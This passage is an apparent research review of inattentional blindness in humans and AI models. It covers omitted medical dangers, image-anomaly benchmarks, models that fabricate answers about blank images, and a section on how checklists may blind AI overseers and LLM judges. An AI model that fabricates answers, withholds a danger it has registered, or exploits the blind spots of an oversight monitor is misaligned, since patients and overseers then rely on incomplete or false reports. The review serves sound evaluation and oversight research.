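In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau point out that the gorilla makes any analysis of correlations invalid, so a student who reported a correlation and missed the gorilla had turned in a worthless answer. Felin and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that finding an irrelevant gorilla is hardly like making a scientific discovery. That may be right about discovery, but the objection has less force for checking.

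The evidence is thin, though. Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is an odds ratio. Of those students, 64% found it, compared with 26% of students with a hypothesis. Wagenmakers and Gronau calculated that the results are about six times more probable if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla than if they make no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 86% confident that hypotheses make students miss it.

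### Not noticing and not reporting

People who say they noticed nothing may still have taken something in. Nartker and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this online with more than 25,000 people, giving each person only one trial that could contain a surprise. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% of the participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of that group answered correctly.

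Guessing would give 50%, so the effect is modest, about what we would see if 27% of these people knew the side and the rest guessed. Even people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did somewhat better than chance as a group. In another experiment, an object crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. Those who denied noticing it were slightly better than chance at naming its colour and shape, but no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

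People also lean towards answering "no". Nartker and colleagues asked some participants the same question when there had been no extra object. In the last experiment, 71% said yes when there was an object and about 7% when there wasn't. Signal detection theory measures this leaning with a number called the criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ≈ −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

The value of c is zero for a checker with no leaning and positive for one that prefers to answer "no". In The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, Simons, who took no part in the study, called inattentional blindness "a side effect of something that we do really, really well", namely concentrating. He agreed that awareness is not all-or-nothing, so some of the misses in the older experiments were probably failures to report rather than to see.

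### Asking an AI model about one finding

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task makes AI models leave out dangers that they would otherwise report. Shin wrote 64 short radiology texts by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings that were more urgent than the nodule. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest presses on the lungs and heart.

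Four models read each text under three instructions. The focused instruction was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one was to report the nodule and mention nothing else, and the open one was to report all clinically significant findings. Two of the four models also judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding. Shin counted a finding as reported only if both judged that it was mentioned.

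| Model | Focused | Strict | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |

GPT-4o omitted 92% of the life-threatening findings under the focused instruction, even though that instruction didn't tell the models to leave anything out. When Shin repeated the test, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up it was asked for in 88% of cases but omitted the life-threatening finding in 80%. It would have scored highly on a benchmark that measured only the work-up.

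Shin defines the *inattentional gap* for a single text as

gap = R(open) − R(task)

where R is 1 if the model reports the danger under that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for a model is the average over the texts for which R(open) is 1. Suppose a model reports the danger in eight of ten texts under the open instruction, and in only two of those eight under the focused one. Its gap is 6/8, or 0.75. The two remaining texts don't count, because the model may simply not recognise those findings as dangerous. Its silence about them under the focused instruction would then have nothing to do with the task.

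This rule can produce a gap even when the instruction has no effect. A model that reported each danger at random 80% of the time under every instruction would still show a gap of about 0.2, because the rule keeps only the texts on which the model happened to succeed under the open instruction. That can't explain the results in the table, where the rates under the open instruction are almost perfect.

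A bigger concern is that the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could miss a warning near the end. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and gave the judges complete answers, the two OpenAI models reported the danger in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. Those rates are still far below the open rate, but the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

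The type of danger also affected how often the models reported it. Shin wrote 36 driving scenes in the same way, each with a request about the vehicle ahead and a hazard such as a child entering the road. Under the focused instruction, the models reported between 58% and 97% of these hazards. Shin's explanation is that a child in the road stands out more than a line in a radiology report.

### Stars on chest X-rays

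Shin also adapted the gorilla experiment for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Shin made 48 test pictures from 12 public chest images by adding a translucent disc or a yellow star over one lung. The models had to either count the pairs of ribs or describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

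Only eight of the 12 images were different radiographs. Two of the others were duplicates, one was a labelled anatomical drawing, and one was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Shin discovered this after the experiment, repeated the analysis with only those eight, and got much the same results. In that analysis, whenever a model reported an object while counting ribs, it had also reported it under the open instruction. If the gap came from random variation, models should have reported some objects only while counting ribs.

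The open instruction is harder to defend because it names artificial objects, a hint that few real checkers would get. It also led GPT-4o to report an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none. The model could still tell the altered images from the others (d′ = 1.38), but part of its high report rate came from a bias toward reporting an object.

### Blind or obedient?

The zeros in the strict column of the table are weak evidence of what the models noticed, because a model may have left something out only because it was told to. The focused results are more informative, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would surely want to hear about a collapsing lung. But a model might still leave out the danger because it takes the scope of the request literally.

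Shin replies that the same is true of people. Viewers missed the gorilla because they were told to count passes, and doctors miss things because of the question they are given. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked to rule out melanoma. On this view, following an instruction narrows attention in both people and models. Shin adds that the more faithfully a model carries out a badly posed request, the more reliably it will omit the urgent finding.

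The point about danger is convincing, since the patient is no better off if the model was only following instructions. The comparison with people is weaker. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers directly whether they had seen a gorilla, and nearly all of those who had missed it still said no. Shin didn't ask the models a similar question, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that failed to take the danger into account from one that did but didn't mention it.

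There is some evidence that the models left the danger out of their answers. In another experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it 88% of the time. None of the added questions concerned the danger, so Haiku seems to have included it once it was writing a longer answer. The OpenAI models never mentioned it, however long their answers became.

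Claude Opus 4.8, one of three flagship models that Shin tested on 24 of the texts, reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions. In one answer it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". When Shin forbade mentioning any other finding or safety caveat and said that doing so would count as a failure, Opus still reported the danger in 96% of cases. It had evidently detected the finding while working on the nodule and prioritized the patient's safety over the instruction. Shin suggests that developers may give different weight to obedience and to safety warnings in training, but did not test this.

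The other two flagships behaved like the older OpenAI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases under the narrow instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, but many of its answers were empty, leaving only 9 usable comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. Size and reasoning ability weren't enough to prevent the omissions. All the models are now well behind the best available, so the rates for particular models are likely out of date, and Opus shows how much rates can differ between models of the same period. Shin also worked alone, without blinded human graders.

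### When the instructions ask for the whole story

Obedience is a poor explanation for why a model overlooks information that its instructions tell it to use. Models overlook such information in *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,246 multiple-choice questions built from 673 short stories. Each question sets a condition, and the story contains another cue that affects the answer. In an invented example, a story mentions that Ana's car is at the mechanic's, and the question asks what she would do if she wanted to cheer up her brother. The right answer is that she visits him by bus, and a tempting wrong answer is that she drives there.

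The best of the 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It handled the condition in the question correctly in 91.4% of cases and the cue in the story in 76.5%. The models ignored the cue in 9% to 21% of cases.

Cai and colleagues call this inattentional blindness. In support, they found that models did well when a question depended on the cue alone, so the second demand does seem to have hurt accuracy. But accuracy also fell, though by less, when the researchers stated the cue outright alongside the question. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in combining two pieces of information, even when neither is hidden. MixRea also has no open instruction like Shin's, which asks a model to report whatever is important in the story, so it can't show that a model would have mentioned the cue if it had been free to.

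They also report that Gemini got every question right for only 42.8% of the stories. This is not evidence of unstable reasoning, although they take such low scores as a sign of it. The stories average a little over three questions each, and a model that got 67.9% of questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all three right for about 31% of three-question stories.

Making the models look at the whole story helped a little. In one method, a model first wrote questions about each sentence, picked out the useful ones and then answered. This raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points in the ten models Cai and colleagues tried. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning was less reliable and made some models worse.

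### A second model with a broader question

Shin got a much larger improvement by adding a checker. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on the 24 texts and omitted the danger every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original text and told it to flag any clinically critical finding the report had left out. It found the missing danger in all 24 cases. Under the focused instruction, Sonnet had reported the danger in only about half of the 64 texts, so its success as a checker probably had more to do with the task than with any special ability.

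With only 24 cases, a critic that missed one danger in ten would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 24 dangers. The cases were also similar, because Shin built them from four nodule descriptions and six dangerous findings. Shin calls the critic open-ended, but its instruction said what kind of fault to look for.

On another 24 texts, which contained no danger, the critic raised three false alerts. In one it disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and in the other two it complained about missing statements that something was normal or stable. It never invented an urgent finding. But suppose 10 reports in 1,000 omit something critical, and the critic catches all 10. At the same false alarm rate, it would also flag about 124 of the other 990, so only one alert in 13 would be about a real omission.

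### What a list of named faults may do to an overseer

AI overseers often work from a list, such as a marking scheme that names the qualities an LLM judge should score, or instructions that name the bugs a code reviewer should look for. If Shin's results carry over to this work, a list may make overseers less likely to report any fault that isn't on it. The effect would be greatest for global implausibility, because nobody can list in advance all the ways sound parts may fail to fit together.

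The easiest remedy is to end the list with "anything else?", but that may not be enough. Yanai and Lercher's students had that question after their three hypotheses, and most still missed the gorilla. It seems safer to give the broad question to a separate checker, as Shin did, or at least to ask it in a separate pass. The length of the answer may also matter. Haiku mentioned the danger far more often when it wrote more, so an overseer limited to a score or a single sentence may leave out a problem it would otherwise have mentioned.

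Shin's critic did check AI output, but the test was limited. The faults were all omissions from short medical reports, the critic had the original text for comparison, and Shin gave it only one instruction. The experiment shows that a broad question worked on these texts, but not that a list would have made the critic miss the same dangers. Testing that would require the same checker to examine the same outputs with and without a list, including some outputs with faults that the list leaves out. AI reviewers of research papers do better when asked to find errors, which suggests that instructions affect checkers as well, but doesn't show what happens to faults nobody asked about.

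## Can AI models tell when a realistic picture shows an impossible scene?

Researchers have tested vision-language models much as Biederman and his colleagues tested their students, using pictures in which something doesn't belong. Some studies ask the model directly whether anything is wrong. Others ask it only to name what it sees, then infer the effect of the oddity from its mistakes.

### Naming a ham on an office desk

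Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) built *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* from 1,862 photographs of scenes without people or animals, such as an office with a laptop on the desk. They used image-editing software to replace an object, such as the laptop, with something of roughly the same real-world size, producing about 14,700 altered pictures. COOCo grades how well an object fits a scene, whereas SCEGRAM's objects either fit or don't. The grade depends on how close the names of the object and the scene are in a numerical map of word meanings, so a large piece of ham scores low in an office. Each scene could have replacements with low, medium and high fit, plus a control with a new object of the same kind, such as another laptop.

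Six small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, had to name the object at given coordinates. They were not asked whether it belonged there, and there is no human score for comparison. They correctly named about 80% of both the original objects and the like-for-like replacements, such as the repainted laptops. Accuracy was about 50% for new objects that fit the scene well and about 40% for those with medium or low fit.

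Most of the fall from 80% to 40% occurs while the object still fits the setting. Many of the replacements were probably just harder to name, because they came from a much broader list than the originals, which were everyday things. The odd setting may account for about ten points.

Merlo and colleagues got better evidence by adding visual noise to pictures. The models were better at naming badly fitting objects when noise obscured the misleading surroundings, and more noise helped more. But the surroundings helped with objects originally in the scene. When heavy noise covered one of these, the models' answers stayed closer to the right name if the rest of the scene was clear.

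The smallest model's internal attention was also higher on objects that didn't fit, even when it misnamed them. This also happened with a separate set of unretouched photographs, so editing traces can't fully explain it. People similarly looked for a long time at the printer on the stove, but neither their looking nor the model's attention is a report that something is wrong.

### Why expectation causes both misses and inventions

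A viewer who combines what the scene suggests with what the eye (or the camera) delivers is, in effect, multiplying odds:

odds after looking = odds from the scene × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose laptops are 1,000 times as common as hams on office desks, and a blurry shape is 20 times as likely to look the way it does if it is a ham than if it is a laptop. The odds still favour a laptop by 50 to 1, so a viewer who goes by the odds will miss the ham when there is one. Suppose also that nine desks in ten have a computer mouse, which puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of a mouse. On one desk, the spot where the mouse would be is three times as likely to look the way it does if no mouse is there. The odds still favour a mouse by 3 to 1, so the viewer will report one even if the desk has none.

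Both answers are probably right for ordinary offices, but they are wrong in the unusual cases that a checker is meant to catch.

*ORIC* (2025) tests whether models miss unexpected objects in ordinary photographs or report expected ones that are absent. A language model picks out objects that are present but hard to recognise in their surroundings, and a program that scores how well a text matches a picture finds absent objects that would fit. The 18 vision-language models and two object detectors tested only had to recognise objects, not comment on anything strange. Their performance dropped substantially, and models made both kinds of error.

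Because the method selects difficult cases, the drop doesn't measure how often such errors happen in everyday use. Training does seem to reduce them. After fine-tuning on 600 examples of this kind, one Qwen model improved on *ORIC*'s test and on two others.

### Parts that are no longer there

More recent models make the same kind of error when an object has lost a part it needs. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited 175 photographs to make 452 pictures that each lack one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and paired each picture with its original. In October 2026 they asked nine models, all released that year, whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The question asks directly about the missing part, so a narrow task can't explain a model's failure to notice that it is gone.

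The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 70.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%. The models were right about 94% to 100% of the original pictures, so they could recognize the parts. Three people answered the same question correctly for 98% of the edited pictures. All nine models gave wrong answers about the same 73 removed parts, and each model's wrong answers were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see".

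If a "not visible" answer counts as a detection, Gemini 3.8 Flash has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 2.8, although GPT caught far fewer missing parts. GPT's figure depends on a single false alarm in 452 originals, so the order could easily be wrong. Still, much of the problem seems to be a strong bias towards answering "it's there" rather than an inability to tell the pictures apart.

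Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models would correct their answers when given a strong hint. After a model had replied, they showed it the picture again with a report that an object detector had not found the part. Correct answers rose by 6 to 30 percentage points, but between 44% and 85% of each model's original errors remained. They gave this report only for edited pictures, where it was true, so the experiment can't show whether the models that changed their answers had looked again or just deferred to the report.

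The gap between the models and people is probably smaller than it looks. The human score is close to perfect partly because the same three people's answers decided which pictures needed re-editing. Running all nine models through the main test also cost only about $18, or less than half a cent a picture, which suggests that most of them were inexpensive and that stronger models may do better.

### An object seen from the wrong place

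A missing handlebar is visible in a single photograph. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, built faults that usually require a comparison of two. They used photorealistic computer-rendered rooms and made each pair as follows:

1. Take three views of the same room from different camera positions, and choose an object that appears in all three, say a chair.
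2. Erase the chair from the second view and fill in the background.
3. Cut the chair out of the third view and paste it into the gap, scaled to its old size.
4. Show the first view next to the altered second view.

The pasted chair and the room around it are each pictured accurately, but the chair is turned the way it would look from the third camera. No single arrangement of furniture could produce both the picture of the chair and the picture of the room.

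People and models saw 615 such pairs, with letters marking the objects in the first view, and had to choose the object that broke the geometry, so they knew that something was wrong. Guessing would be right 7.9% of the time. People scored 84.8%, compared with 34.2% for the best model, GPT-5, and 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5 did slightly worse at its highest setting (30.2%) than at its lowest. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

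Cutting and pasting leaves traces, and a model might detect those instead of the impossible geometry. Khangaonkar and colleagues checked this by erasing the chair and pasting back the same view of it, which left the traces but removed the inconsistency. GPT-5 then chose the chair only 15.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for untouched pictures, so the traces evidently had little effect. But because GPT-5 sometimes chose these objects even when nothing was wrong with them, its real sensitivity to the fault is closer to 20 percentage points than 34.

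### Faults that image generators make by accident

Researchers planted the faults described so far. Image generators also produce many by accident, and several teams have studied whether AI checkers can find them.

Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images*, collected about 21,500 realistic pictures from three image generators into a benchmark called AnomReason. Models had to list what was wrong with each picture and explain why. Their F1 score combines the share of the benchmark's listed faults that they found with the share of their own claims that matched one. GPT-4o scored 0.51, the newer GPT-5 0.41, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.18.

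That order is suspicious, and the answer key probably explains it. A pipeline built on GPT-4o drafted the list of faults, and people could only accept or reject its entries. The key therefore omits any fault GPT-4o missed, and a model that describes faults the way GPT-4o does has an advantage. There is also no human score for comparison, so AnomReason provides little evidence about how well these models notice faults.

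In *SALART-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people write and check the questions instead. They tested 20 models on 356 real photographs and 475 generated pictures with one conspicuous fault each, such as an elephant with an extra trunk. They tested the commercial models in April 2026. The first question was whether the picture contained an obvious abnormality.

| Checker | Faulty pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged |
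|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% |
| People | 100% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged almost all of the impossible scenes, but it also flagged half of the real photographs. Its d′, which measures how well it separates the two regardless of how readily it flags pictures, is about 2.5. Flash Lite flags pictures much less often and has about the same d′. These scores may overstate the models' ability to spot impossible scenes, because every faulty picture was AI-generated and every sound one was real, so a model could score well just by recognising AI-generated pictures.

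The models also had to answer further questions locating and describing the fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four questions correctly for only 53% of the faulty pictures, so it gave a wrong location or explanation for many of the pictures it flagged. Zhang and colleagues also had 119 generated pictures from before they introduced a fault. For every one, Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed at least one false claim about a fault's location or appearance.

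How many pictures a model flags depends heavily on how it is asked. In *TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 inspected pictures from five generators. When asked only to rate how consistent a picture was with the real world, it gave nearly all of them high marks. It was then given the full instructions that the human raters had used. Among the pictures made from one set of prompts, it flagged 15% of those that most raters considered faulty. When Fu and colleagues replaced the single judgement with 18 questions about floating objects, impossible shadows and so on, it flagged 52%. On another set of prompts, the figure rose from 20% to 48%.

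This looks like a strong argument for checklists. But the false alarm rate rose as well, and it can be worked out from the published figures. With separate questions on the first set, GPT-5.5 flagged 33.3% of all pictures, 24.2% of its flags were wrong, and 51.4% of the pictures were sound:

false alarm rate = 0.333 × 0.242 / 0.514 ≈ 0.16

The rate with the single judgement was about 0.02. So d′ rose from roughly 0.96 to 1.05 on one set and from 0.99 to 1.06 on the other. The separate questions made GPT-5.5 much more likely to object but hardly any better at telling faulty pictures from sound ones. That can still be worthwhile when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

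### How well do people do?

The human scores near 100% come from pictures whose faults other people had already agreed on. Zhang's team, for example, kept a picture only if three reviewers accepted its description. People do less well, and agree less, when nobody has screened the faults. Fu and colleagues found pictures that one rater considered fully consistent and another completely inconsistent, as well as garbled text that all three raters missed.

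Negar Kamali and colleagues (2025) ran the largest human study of this kind, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They gathered 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people on whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They also sorted the telltale signs into five kinds:

- **Anatomical:** a hand with too many fingers, or limbs that merge.
- **Stylistic:** waxy skin, or a glossy, overly cinematic look.
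- **Functional:** objects that couldn't work as built, and unreadable text.
- **Physical:** shadows or reflections that don't match the scene.
- **Sociocultural:** situations that would be very unlikely or inappropriate in real life.

A viewer can spot a sixth finger by looking at the hand alone. Sociocultural faults are more like Biederman's hydrant in a kitchen, because each person and object may look right on its own even though the combination is strange.

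People identified complicated scenes as generated more easily than simple portraits, presumably because there are more chances for the generator to make mistakes in a crowd. They also did better when they could look for longer, which is consistent with the eye-movement experiments.

Kamali's participants had to say whether a picture was real, not what was wrong with it. Someone could correctly call a picture fake because the skin looked waxy, without noticing an impossible reflection. The study therefore doesn't show how often people notice implausible scenes, and its accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with those of the models.

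### Registering a problem and answering anyway

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used an extreme case to separate failing to notice a problem from failing to report it. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions about pictures, then replaced each picture with a black rectangle. Three tests sorted the 9,000 results:

- **Did the black picture register?** Hong and Quan measured how probable the model found statements such as "The image is completely black", before and after the swap. The average log-probability of each word or word fragment had to rise by more than 1.5 for at least one statement, which is a factor of about 4.5.
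- **Did it affect the answer?** They compared the model's probabilities for the words of its answer with and without the picture, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
- **What did the model do?** It could refuse, or it could answer as though it had seen something.

In 28.1% of cases, the black picture registered and changed the word probabilities, but the model still made up an answer, a pattern Hong and Quan call *split beliefs*. Models refused in 47.8% of cases. In another 18.6%, the black picture registered but barely affected the answer, and in 5.6% it didn't register at all. Pixtral-12B showed split beliefs in 72% of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98%. Two people read a sample of the responses without seeing the measurements, and 20 of the 25 split-belief answers they agreed on contained no hint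 that the picture was black.

An earlier version of the paper reported a 75.9% share of split beliefs, but its test had counted many plain refusals as inventions. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the claim that split beliefs are the dominant pattern. They have also narrowed their claim about what happens inside the models. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. This shows that the internal activity reflects the absence of a picture, but not that the model has the evidence needed for a correct answer or that the signal influences what it writes. Hong and Quan add that some questions have sensible answers without a picture, and that a black frame is an extreme stimulus.

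That last limit matters most here. Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer about a black picture 93% of the time, but in the missing-parts study it reported 71% of the removed parts as visible. A model that usually refuses to answer about a blank picture may therefore still describe a part that is missing from an object, such as a kettle's spout.

Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B. It separated edited pictures from originals with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the answer the model gave without reasoning. The gap could mean that the model detects the missing part but fails to report it, or that the classifier learned to recognise the editing itself. The classifier did just as well when it used a patch of the picture far from the missing part, which supports the second explanation. So neither study has shown that a model detects an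 impossible scene without reporting it.

### Are impossible scenes harder than malformed objects?

The SALART-VQA results allow the most direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues sorted the faults by type. One type is a single part with a warped or smeared shape. Another, called plausibility, includes impossible shadows, reflections and support. The table gives the share of pictures in which a model detected, located and described the fault correctly.

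| Model | Malformed part | Scene plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 7.7% |

Five of the six models did better on scene plausibility than on malformed parts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, because Claude Opus 4.6 did better on malformed parts. But the percentages fit groups of only 59 malformed parts and 39 plausibility faults, so Claude's result would be 12 out of 59 against 4 out of 39, a difference that could easily be chance.

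The plausibility group also mixes different kinds of faults. A checker can spot some of them, such as garbled text, without looking at the rest of the scene. Every fault in the benchmark also had to fit inside a box, which ruled out pictures that make no sense as a whole but have nothing in particular wrong with them.

The spatial test offers a second comparison. Some pasted objects lean visibly, like a chair with two legs in the air, and a viewer can notice that in the altered picture alone. Others stand upright and look wrong only next to the first view. GPT-5 found 35.3% of the leaning objects and 30.4% of the upright ones, while people found 86.3% and 80.1%. Having to compare the two views lowered both scores by about the same amount. Khangaonkar and colleagues estimated the lean from the camera angles, so the split is approximate, but it gives no sign that GPT-5 is especially weak at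 comparing views.

Fu and colleagues group their 18 questions into object, interaction and scene levels. Scores based only on the object questions had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.25 for the interaction questions and 0.17 for the scene questions. But there were seven object questions and only three scene questions, and the raters gave each picture an overall score without saying which fault had bothered them. The correlations also don't measure how many faults of each kind GPT-5.5 missed. Nor does the grouping match the distinction between local and global faults, since TerraVis counts a dog working in an office as an object-level violation, although there may be nothing wrong with the dog.

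The other studies test only malformed objects or only implausible scenes, or they don't score the two separately. COOCo and ORIC place well-formed objects in unexpected settings and include no malformed ones. MissingBench-Verified shows incomplete objects in ordinary settings, and AnomReason's scores combine all types of anomaly.

There is good evidence that models miss many impossible scenes that people catch, but none of it shows that they do worse on these scenes than on malformed objects. The little direct evidence slightly favors the opposite conclusion, and the missing-parts results show that recent models overlook serious faults in a single object about half the time. A fair test would use pictures of a kettle without a spout in a kitchen and an intact kettle in a bathtub, check that people find both equally odd, and ask the same models the same open question about each.

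## Can language models find contradictions spread across a long text?

Two sentences that contradict each other in a long text may be thousands of words apart. To catch the contradiction, a checker has to remember the first sentence and recognize that it is relevant when it reaches the second. Researchers often test this with stories, because a story provides most of the facts about its invented world.

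### Why length makes the task harder

A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of statements to compare. Doubling the length from 200 statements to 400 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 19,900 to 79,800. Some contradictions only appear when a checker considers three statements together, such as "A came before B", "B came before C" and "C came before A".

When a program looks for contradictions by comparing statements two at a time, false alarms are a bigger problem than the number of comparisons. A text of 200 statements has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can easily compare. But if the program wrongly reports a contradiction once in every 1,000 pairs, it would report about 20 contradictions in a perfectly consistent text of that length.

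*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tried using a small language model to compare every pair of sentences in a short story. A story counted as faulty if any pair seemed contradictory. The method flagged every faulty story, but also more than nine in ten of the sound ones, and it almost never pointed to the right sentences. Sentences that seem contradictory in isolation are often consistent in context. For example, a door can be locked in one paragraph and open in a later one if somebody unlocked it in between.

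A large language model can use all the earlier words at once as it processes each new one, so it doesn't have to check pairs of sentences one by one. If the whole text fits in the model's input, the model can access the earlier sentence that a later one contradicts. The experiments test whether it uses that sentence to detect the contradiction.

### Plot holes in short stories

Sclar and her co-authors studied continuity errors, the kind of plot hole in which a story contradicts a fact it has already established. They define a continuity error as a statement presented as true in the story that the story's other statements together imply is false. A fuller version of the definition also includes readers' background beliefs, because readers bring common sense to a story. In *Citizen Kane*, for instance, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film investigating his last words. The contradiction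 depends on knowing that nobody hears the last words of a person who dies alone.

They planted errors in old fairy tales, legends and other short stories as follows:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists the facts established in the first.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. The program keeps facts of middling importance, because contradicting a trivial one changes nothing and contradicting a central one produces nonsense.
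3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. GPT-4o sees the result with the changed lines marked, and judges whether they really contradict the opening.

At least three people then read each story, and it stayed in the set only if most of them agreed the error was real. About 70% of the stories passed. One of these has two sentences that are each fine alone but contradict each other. In the first, a traveller eating at a house where some girls have given him meat says that he never saw them again. In the second, a paragraph later, the girls are standing near him.

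The resulting benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 faulty stories and 207 unedited originals, with an average length of 731 words. In the detection task, a model only has to determine whether a story contains a continuity error. In the localisation task, it also has to identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts.

Sclar and her colleagues also built a set of 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words. The table gives detection results for both sets, with false alarm rates and d′ (a measure of how well a checker separates faulty stories from sound ones) calculated from the published precision and recall.

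| Checker | Short: hit rate | Short: false alarm rate | Short: d′ | Long: hit rate | Long: false alarm rate | Long: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.5 | – | – | – |

The human scores come from nine undergraduates studying English, who judged 50 of the short stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched their accuracy of 76%, but people mostly erred by overlooking details, while the models often reported contradictions that weren't there. The models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, or miscounted who was still alive. In one story, a character promises not to try on any suit more than once and then tries on several suits, which Claude called a contradiction.

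OpenAI's o1 had a lower accuracy, 70%, because it missed more than half of the errors. But it hardly ever flagged a sound story, and it had the highest d′ of the four. Its d′ estimate is rough because it depends on only about four false alarms.

All three models did much worse on the longer stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 77% of the faulty long stories, but also 64% of the sound ones. It identified the right sentences in 33% of the faulty long stories, compared with 64% of the faulty short ones. For o1, that figure fell from 32% on short stories to 12% on long ones.

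Length may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets differ in other ways. The long stories were all fairy tales, and the paper's lead author checked most of them alone. Within the short set, 13 of 14 models did significantly worse on longer stories, but the correlations were weak, between −0.10 and −0.20.

More reasoning gave mixed results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on short stories rose from 66% to 73% when it reasoned before answering. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its detection but lowered its combined score for detection and localisation. At high effort, its overall accuracy on the long stories was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Sclar and her colleagues noticed that reasoning models tended to settle on a wrong idea about where the plot hole was and keep arguing for it.

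All the faulty stories contained text by GPT-4-turbo, while the sound ones were human originals, so the models may have been detecting the editing instead of the contradiction. To test this, the team replaced the originals with complete AI rewrites in which all three acts followed the changed fact. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as before, so the editing probably hadn't helped them much.

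Both did far worse when the "sound" stories had started as faulty ones and GPT-4o had added an explanation for the contradiction. They may have noticed the contradiction and ignored the explanation. But nobody checked whether the explanations resolved the contradictions, so some of these stories may still have been faulty.

All these scores date from 2025 and come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. FlawedFictions also has no local faults for comparison, so a model that misses 58% of planted contradictions might miss just as many equally serious errors within a single sentence.

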